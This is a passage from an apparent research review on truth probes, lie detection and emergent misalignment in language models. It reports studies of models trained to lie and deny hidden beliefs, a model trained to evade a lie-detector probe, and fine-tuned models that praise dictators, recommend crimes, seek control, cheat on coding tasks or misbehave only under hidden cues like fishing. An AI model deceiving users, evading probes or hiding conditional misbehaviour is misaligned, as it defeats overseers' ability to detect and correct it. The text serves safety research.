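| Opinions added to the prompt (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*) | The view of a character in the prompt | The views of people the prompt doesn't mention |
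| Bob's questions (Mallen and colleagues) | What the model is about to answer | What Alice, or any competent labeller, would answer |

### Lies that probes miss

Recent work has focused on lies, where a model's words and its beliefs are supposed to differ. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes scored about 0.55 on two kinds of lie, barely better than chance.

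The first test looked for sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and gave a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the second test, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then presented true and false statements. A probe for literal truth and a probe for whatever the user expects should classify these statements in opposite ways, so a score near chance suggests that the probes tracked neither reliably.

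A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions ranging from general to specific, and that a probe trained on one kind of truth picks up a mixture of them. On this account, the model has the general concept, but training a probe on ordinary facts is not enough to select it. The sycophancy result might have another explanation, because a model that defers to somebody with a doctorate may really have changed its estimate of what is true. In that case, the model was not lying and the probe was not wrong.

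Two further findings complicate the pointing view. Steering the model along the specific directions made it more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made it slightly worse, so it may be that a probe can read the general direction even though the model doesn't use it. Post-training also moved the directions. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained model and 0.62 in the chat version. The concept survived post-training, but a probe fitted beforehand would have become less useful for detecting sycophantic lies, which are among the lies people care about most.

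A probe's training prompts strongly affect what it learns. If the prompts always ask for correct answers, truth coincides with whatever answer the prompt prescribes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that a probe trained this way cannot distinguish the two, but that truth can still be decoded with better-chosen examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and identifies training data as the biggest difference between them. Probes trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in ordinary chat. In *Rift* (2026), a lie probe for a small Qwen model transferred perfectly between subjects, but it may have learned to recognise the fixed templates used for the honest and deceptive prompts.

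The most thorough test so far comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and argue that many earlier tests may not have contained any lies. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. They examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that the models in most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

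They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One set treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, these models write in their reasoning that the user is female and use feminine endings, but they deny having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

Detectors that read activations or output probabilities did reasonably well when a prompt told the original models to lie. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, and guessing would score 0.50. The best of these detectors read the model's activations when it was asked afterwards whether it had lied. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because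 the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in an influential 2025 study. Its probe had seemed to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, but the corrected figure was 73.2%.

They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes. This is partly because proving that a model is lying requires another way to find out what it believes, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they can confirm by other means. A model can also learn to evade a particular probe, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports training a model to evade the paper's own readout.

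No experiment of this kind has yet tested a probe on questions that no human could answer when the model was trained. Researchers could do this with computer-checked proofs, by fitting a probe to elementary arithmetic and scoring it on theorems proved after the model's training ended, along with false variants of them. If the probe did well, it would have separated truth from human opinion in at least one subject. Researchers would need to test separately whether the same direction works outside mathematics, but Ying and colleagues found that their probes transferred between logical and empirical statements, which gives some reason for optimism.

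## Whether larger models make concepts easier to pick out

If supervision only has to select a concept, it should get easier as models improve, because a better model should represent the concept more clearly. Researchers can test this by checking whether probes become more accurate, one direction works for more kinds of statement, fewer labels are enough, or separately trained models represent the world more similarly. Probes do seem to become more accurate and more general, at least in open models. But none of these trends would show that supervision gets safer. For that, the intended concept has to become clearer relative to competing concepts, such as human opinion, and a larger model may represent those more clearly too.

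### Probe accuracy

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had Qwen models of different sizes argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained linear probes to tell the two apart. The probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70% to 80% of the time in models with 7 or 14 billion, and more than 90% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. Some of this improvement may have come from larger models being better at writing deceptive arguments. A judge classed 66.5% of the smallest model's attempts at deception as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the largest model's, though the researchers tried to filter out the failed attempts.

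The prompted lies that Cooney and colleagues used give a better comparison, because they kept only trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Larger models knowing more facts therefore can't explain the trend. They ran four lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and compared the results with each model's score on a general index of ability. The rank correlations were between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that detection improved with every step up in ability. (One of the four read the model's written reasoning, not its activations or output probabilities.)

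Cooney and colleagues measured this trend only for lies that models were prompted to tell. Their detectors did much worse on models trained to lie, but those models all came from two similar 27-billion-parameter models, so they could not show any effect of size. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later used much more varied training data, and their probes worked well on most of the models trained to lie that they took from the earlier study. In a separate test, their probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family than on larger ones.

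All of these are open models. Cooney and colleagues cite a result from one closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on which similar probes performed poorly. We can't tell from one model whether its ability or something else about it was responsible, so we don't know whether the trend continues in the most capable closed models.

### One direction for more kinds of statement

Marks and Tegmark's truth probes generalized better in larger versions of Llama-2, and their plots of the activations suggest why. In the 7-billion-parameter version, statements comparing two numbers clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion version, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction for "*x* is larger than *y*" pointed the opposite way from the direction for "*x* is smaller than *y*", so a probe trained on one kind of statement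 would have reversed the labels on the other. In the 70-billion version, the two directions lined up.

Marks and Tegmark's interventions fit this account. They ran their Spanish-word experiment with a direction computed from both kinds of number comparison. Adding it to false statements moved the answers 26% of the way towards "true" in the 13-billion-parameter model and 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Subtracting it from true statements moved the answers 53% of the way towards "false" in the smaller model and 103% in the larger one. So the larger model seems to use something that numbers and vocabulary have in common.

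Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes can handle negation, where earlier probes had failed. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the same facts with "not" added. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-2-13B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the models rather than the probes, though they counted any score better than guessing as a success. The newer Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger Llama-2-13B, so a model's general ability seems to matter more than its number of parameters.

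They also checked that the probes were not learning the distinction themselves. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. On the pretrained model, the probes all scored a perfect 1.0.

The layer a researcher probes can matter as much as the size of the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe was nearly perfect on plain statements from the fourth layer onwards, but it classified negated statements backwards until about the tenth. Marks and Tegmark saw something similar in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations started out opposed, became perpendicular, and lined up in later layers. A test at an early layer could therefore suggest that a model lacks a general concept of truth when it forms one in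 a later layer.

These comparisons stop at 70 billion parameters, so they don't show whether truth directions keep getting more general in models ten times that size.

### The number of labels

There is much less evidence on whether larger models need fewer labels. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained linear probes to predict, from a question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. The probes needed few labelled examples for factual questions. On one set of questions, about medals, they had a sizeable advantage over other methods only with a 70-billion-parameter model. The direction they learned from trivia stayed near chance on school mathematics however many trivia questions were used, which suggests that more labels of the same kind don't help when a probe has learned something that doesn't apply to the new subject.

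The paper doesn't settle whether larger models need fewer labels, and the effect could go either way. Larger models produce longer lists of activations (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion version of Llama-2 and 8,192 in the 70-billion one), which gives a probe more ways to fit its labels by accident. But if a concept is more salient in a larger model, a probe should need fewer examples to find it. In the largest GPT-4-family model, prompts with five examples caught up with fine-tuning, which suggests that the effect of salience is stronger, though prompting and probing are different methods. Researchers could find out by fitting probes with 10, 30, 100 and 300 plain statements to every model in one family, and recording how many each model needs to reach 90% accuracy on negated statements.

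### Agreement between separately trained models

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners will arrive at similar concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

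To measure agreement between a vision model and a language model, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with the language model, and counted how many items were on both lists:

agreement = average over all pairs of (number of items on both lists) / 10

If a photograph of a beagle and its caption share three of their ten nearest neighbours, the pair scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01, because two random sets of ten items from 1,023 rarely overlap. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on the most tasks also represented images most similarly to one another.

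Part of such a trend can be an illusion. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures rise with size even when two models have nothing in common. Longer lists of activations look more alike by chance, and deeper models provide more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recomputed the score many times. They took a score τ that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time, and used it as the new zero:

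calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

The correction shrinks a raw score of 0.40 to about 0.14 if τ is 0.30. It cut the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure of overall similarity, but left it near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. The researchers conclude that models' representations are increasingly alike in which things are close to each other, but not in how far apart everything is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, and argues that models converge on relationships more than on exact distances.

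Comparing vision and language models on a larger collection of images makes their agreement look much weaker. Among 1,024 photographs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead, so the two kinds of model agree about broad categories and little else. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the larger collection at least partly explains the fall, since ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. But pairs of vision models and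 pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same stricter test.

Researchers also disagree about whether agreement is still rising. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the more recent ones did not continue the earlier trend when ability was measured with reasoning benchmarks. Extending the old trend line predicted the new models' agreement worse than guessing their average. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, although agreement remains well below that between two models of the same kind. A small model can also reach higher agreement than a much larger one. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the text that accompanies web images,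 reached an agreement score of 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, over 600 times larger, reached 0.154.

This matters for supervision because alignment depends on fine distinctions. An honest answer and one that only sounds honest have the same topic, tone and vocabulary, so two models could agree about every broad category and still separate these answers differently. Language models agree with one another in much more detail than with vision models. But they learn from overlapping human text, so they could all represent "what an expert would say" the same way and all lack a separate concept of truth.

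Agreement among models also doesn't show that they agree with people. Two strong chess programs may choose the same move for reasons that no grandmaster understands, because the demands of the game led both to it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the match with people as a separate question and tests whether the factors thought to make models more alike also make them more like human brains. Colours provide some direct evidence of a match with people. Huh and colleagues describe language models that arrange colours much as people perceive them, and more closely as the models get better at predicting text. That is encouraging, but people agree far more about colours than about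 fairness or consent.

### Whether the rivals sharpen too

A concept can become much easier to select while supervision becomes less likely to select it. Take the labeller from the earlier calculation, who is right 90% of the time and makes predictable mistakes. Each label reduces truth's lead over "what this labeller would say" by about 0.45 bits, and learning which concept is meant takes at least one label for every 0.53 bits. With invented numbers for three models:

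| Model | Bits to select truth | Bits to select the labeller's opinion | Labels needed for truth | Labels until the opinion fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 70 | 38 | 110 |
| Large, only truth sharper | 5 | 70 | 10 | 143 |
| Large, both sharper | 5 | 7 | 10 | 4 |

Both concepts are far easier to select in the last row's model than in the small model, but the labeller's opinion becomes the better explanation of the labels before there are enough of them to identify truth. A study of probe accuracy could find the same improvement in both large models.

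Larger models may well represent the rival concepts more clearly, since a better predictor of text should also be better at predicting people's mistakes. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them. This would make the models fairer in many uses, but a human simulator also relies on an accurate account of people's mistakes.

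Larger models may also contain more concepts that fit the same labels. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe for deception, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until probes no longer worked. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. These could be different concepts that all fit the labels, or one concept spread over more activation dimensions. They didn't test which, but one could find out by checking whether the directions give different results on new kinds of lies.

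Some of the additional concepts in larger models may be ones that people lack, especially as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that do well at many tasks, and accept that a system built for a narrow purpose might use shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Researchers would struggle to find concepts that people lack by using probes, because they can only fit a probe to a distinction they already know how to label.

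Nobody seems to have measured the margin between truth and human opinion across a range of model sizes. Marks and Tegmark's interventions allow a rough comparison between truth and how likely the text is, which should be easier to tell apart. Their best truth direction moved answers from "false" towards "true" 15 percentage points further than a likelihood direction did in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 13 points further in the 70-billion-parameter model. For moving answers from "true" towards "false", the difference grew from 43 points in the smaller model to 68 in the larger one. This is mildly encouraging, but the statements they used can't separate truth from common belief.

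Evidence from the GPT-4 family, which was at the frontier in 2023, is also mixed. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, as expected if the margin were growing, but students readily copied errors when the prompt contained the supervisor's opinion.

Burns guessed in 2022 that language models of the time had a feature that meant roughly "what a human would say is true", and that a separate feature for what the model itself takes to be true would appear only in superhuman models. If that is right, tests on weaker models can't show which of the two features a method will select, because those models have only the first. A method could pass every test on weaker models and still select the first feature in superhuman ones.

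Llama's success at labelling popular misconceptions is only weak evidence against Burns's guess, because the model could have relied on expert opinion. A more direct test would be to score probes on newly proved theorems, as suggested earlier, across several models from one family. If the guess is right, models too weak to prove the theorems should have a single truth-like feature that stays near 50/50 on them, and stronger models should have a second feature that is confident and correct.

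## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

If training selects concepts that a model already has, a narrow set of examples should change the model's behaviour wherever the selected concept applies. Some of the best evidence for this involves unwanted concepts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

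### How strong the effect is

In the training examples, users asked for ordinary help with Python, and the assistant gave them code with security holes without warning them. Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and training on nearly identical insecure code mostly didn't either when users had asked for it as material for a security course. So the broad change seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them.

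Betley and colleagues classed 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a wider set of 48 they chose in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight were picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, so the lower figure is the better guide. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and trained 12 open models on the same code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both training runs.

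Bad advice has a stronger effect than bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). The models gave misaligned answers to the eight selected questions 17% to 35% of the time, so smaller models are also susceptible.

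*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour often misbehaved in different ways. Wang and colleagues noticed that their code-trained models tended to express a desire for control, while the advice-trained ones gave users harmful recommendations. So if narrow training selects an existing concept, it does not always select the same one.

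### Concepts that predate the bad training

Wang and colleagues looked for the selected concept by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary described earlier, on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. From its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most on questions likely to bring out misalignment. They then added each of these features to the original model's activations to see which caused bad behaviour.

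The most effective feature is called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary web text, it responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model talk like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones in this study. Several other features with large effects responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

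The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where a grader gave a reasoning model higher scores for wrong answers. Each score carries so little information that it seems unlikely the grader taught the model a villainous character from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. The models sometimes named the character they were playing, such as a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning.

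Reversing the misalignment also took little data. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, studied repeated cycles of misalignment and repair, and found that the apparently rapid repair largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, replies that the difference in length came from safe answers that Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, so the criticism may not apply to earlier experiments.

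A feature that becomes more active after fine-tuning might only be a by-product of the change. Nadaf therefore identified the relevant part of the activations before any bad training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the response is identical, the difference in activations reflects who is supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this in four subjects and kept the four most important directions from each, out of 5,120 dimensions. The sets of directions from different subjects overlapped by 51% on average, compared with about 0.08% for random sets.

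Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step:

edited activations = original activations − the part that lies along the chosen directions

Removing the directions reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the directions to the original model, which had received no bad training. As they were added more strongly, misalignment rose from 0% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent. This is strong evidence that the original model already had a concept of recklessness, or something close to it, that could produce broad misalignment.

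Nadaf's result is weaker evidence that pretraining supplied the concept, because the model had already been through post-training. All the measurements also come from this one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf could not tell whether the procedure had removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model while it wrote its answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so other parts of the network may have contributed by then.

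Independently trained models seem to change in similar places. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their link to misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations recurred in every fine-tuned model examined.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to be reckless only about medicine, but that rule is more complicated than being reckless in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selecting "reckless adviser" takes 5 bits and restricting it to medicine takes another 10. If all the training examples are about medicine, both rules fit them equally well, so the extra 10 bits don't improve the fit.

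Experiments support this explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues had earlier found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer a model trained on risky financial advice towards a narrower solution by varying the learning rate in several ways. None of the resulting models fitted the bad examples equally well but behaved much better elsewhere.

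Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a fairly regular relationship between the narrow and broad effects. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers, using many different settings, and counted how often the behaviour appeared on the training topic and on new topics. For each pair of topics, the results fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

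Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line. These settings could reduce the broad effect, but mainly by weakening the narrow one too. The line predicted results less reliably for a model left out of the calculation, especially for unsafe advice.

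Changing which layers were trained did alter the slope for unsafe advice. Between medical and do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If α were −1 in both cases (an invented figure), a model that gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 60% of the time after early-layer training and about 40% after late-layer training. Narrower solutions therefore exist, although ordinary training tends not to find them. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behaviour spread almost fully to new topics.

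Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about avoiding the broad effect. Their models learned to write insecure code early and became broadly misaligned later. On average, the models had acquired 93% of the coding skill at the last point before misalignment appeared, so stopping there avoided most of the damage. This need not contradict the line that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because they measured the same character trait on two topics, while writing insecure code is a skill.

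Adding good examples from other topics encourages a model to learn the more complicated rule, but it can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It had apparently learned to be malicious in contexts involving fish or the sea.

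With insecure code too, good examples limited when the bad concept applied without removing it. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to write its answer inside a piece of Python code, the rate was 22.3%. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples also remained misaligned when the prompt had a similar cue. Ordinary tests would miss this, although Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and their tests still detected no misalignment.

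### What sort of character would write this

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with the persona selection model, which treats an AI assistant as a character that the language model has learned to simulate. They ask what sort of character would give the answer *y* to the request *x* in a training example. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character, including in situations the example does not cover. For example, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to wish them harm in other ways.

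One can write this as the same kind of Bayesian inference that explained in-context learning:

P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character | request)

Suppose the odds that the assistant is honest rather than malicious start at 1,000 to 1. A malicious programmer would give the insecure answer half the time, and an honest one would give it 5% of the time by mistake. Each insecure answer therefore shifts the odds toward malice by a factor of ten, and after three the odds are even. If the user had asked for insecure code, as in the security-course examples, both programmers would probably have supplied it, and the odds would barely change. Those examples should therefore do much less damage.

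The calculation assumes that fine-tuning only updates beliefs about a character, which Marks and colleagues think is too strong. The calculation also leaves out other characters who would write insecure code, such as an incompetent programmer or a sarcastic one. The persona account can usually explain a misaligned model's character afterwards, but it is worse at predicting which character training on a new dataset will bring out.

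Its most useful application is inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions in the training examples so that the bad behaviour no longer implies a bad character. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began each bad example with a sentence telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant, then tested the trained model without that sentence. Models trained this way on insecure code or on examples of cheating at tasks still learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less broad misalignment.

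It even worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These preferences are harmless, yet training on them had also caused some misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treated them as a sign of bad intent. That is possible, but it shows that the explanation can be stretched to fit even harmless data.

According to Tan and colleagues, an instruction that already makes a bad answer likely also makes it less surprising, so training on that answer puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The instruction's meaning matters, because one with similar wording that did not mention the bad behaviour failed to prevent misalignment. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), found that instructions which brought out a bad behaviour more strongly before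 training tended to be better at preventing it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

Inoculation makes bad behaviour less common by default, but the model can still produce it. Dubiński and colleagues brought it back with prompts that resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when the prompts had the opposite meaning. They also retested the security-course control on GPT-4.1 and found significant misalignment when the new questions stated an educational purpose. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts are most likely to bring the behaviour back when they put the model's activations in a state close to the one they were in during training. This closeness was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning. Dubiński and colleagues reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by training on the model's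 own answers or on answers that included reasoning.

### Whether the character is all there is

If the assistant's character explains all of its behaviour, aligning the model mostly means selecting a good character. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character explains everything. On one extreme view, the network has goals of its own and only acts the part of the assistant, often pictured as an alien creature called a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals.

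In an intermediate case, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character the user seems to find most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters had it as a goal, and probing the assistant's character for manipulative intent would find nothing wrong.

Marks and colleagues tested whether the assistant's preferences affect only the assistant's own turns in a conversation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. The model completed it with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave each result about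 a 50% chance.

The model was completing the user's words, so this is evidence that post-training changed more than what it writes as the assistant. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it simulates. Marks and colleagues don't think the observations they discuss strongly favour one view over another.

### Rival explanations and awkward results

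Nadaf compares the persona account with the accumulation account, in which training makes many small changes to the weights to fit the bad examples, and the broad effect is a by-product because some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf measured how the first step of training would change the probability of misaligned answers relative to good ones. In 69% of the groups of questions, insecure code pushed this measure further towards misalignment than the same code with an educational purpose. This fits the persona account, since only the implied intent differed.

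But the difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both datasets, and ordinary helpful chat moved the measure further towards misalignment than insecure code did. Much of the early movement therefore has nothing to do with bad intent, as the accumulation account would predict. By the end of training, the models' answers no longer showed the contrast that made the original experiment persuasive. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

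The two accounts also differ on what should happen when a fixed amount of bad data is spread over more subjects. On one, bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount about medicine alone. On the other, the weight changes from different subjects might partly cancel out. Nadaf found that four subjects together raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the sum of their separate effects on the weights could explain. But the result reversed on a measure that also counted changes to good answers, and the rate of misaligned answers did not clearly confirm it either.

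Another possible explanation is that bad training undoes earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, as one might expect if they had more safety training to undo. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found equally strong effects after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

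In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that bad training also damages a model's ability to simulate characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 characters, rating every item from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose an extreme rating 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% of the time after, as though its characters had lost much of their nuance. The models also became less consistent when they repeated an answer as the same character, and their consistency score fell by 75% on average.

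The models' scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably, so they had not simply become less capable. But training on secure code also reduced consistency by 60% and raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%, so most of the lost consistency seems to come from fine-tuning in general. The remaining difference is a problem for the simplest version of the pointing view, because it suggests that training can damage the set of concepts it is supposed to select from.

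Vetter and colleagues tested more directly where the bad character comes from. They identified features that cause misalignment in open models, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

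On the persona account, this is plausibly because a story about a villain is weak evidence of what the assistant is like, whereas a villainous reply to a user is strong evidence. Vetter and colleagues also consider whether the phrasing of machine-written text plays a role. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that such phrasing isn't necessary. They trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones. But even the upvoted answers caused some, so part of the effect again seems to come from fine-tuning itself.

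In human supervision, the most important errors may be those a model can exploit. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and its toxic persona feature became more active. On the persona account, a labeller's random mistakes are weak evidence that the assistant has a bad character, because honest assistants are also sometimes rewarded for wrong answers. But if the labeller repeatedly rewards solutions designed to fool them, a dishonest character fits the rewards best.

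## Experiments and remedies where the concept is absent or faint

In the poem experiment described earlier, Llama's own labels did no better than random guesses because it had no information that the sun mattered. No other search without labels could have reliably done better. Suppose two people give the search the same poems and prompt, but one always prefers the poem that mentions the sun and the other always prefers the poem that doesn't. The search gets identical input from both, so it has no basis for labelling the poems differently for each person. If 80% of its labels match one person's preferences, 20% match the other's, and the average is 50% whatever the method. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that their algorithm cannot discover such an idiosyncratic taste. One label would distinguish these two people, and a few more would rule out similar tastes,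 such as a liking for poems about summer.

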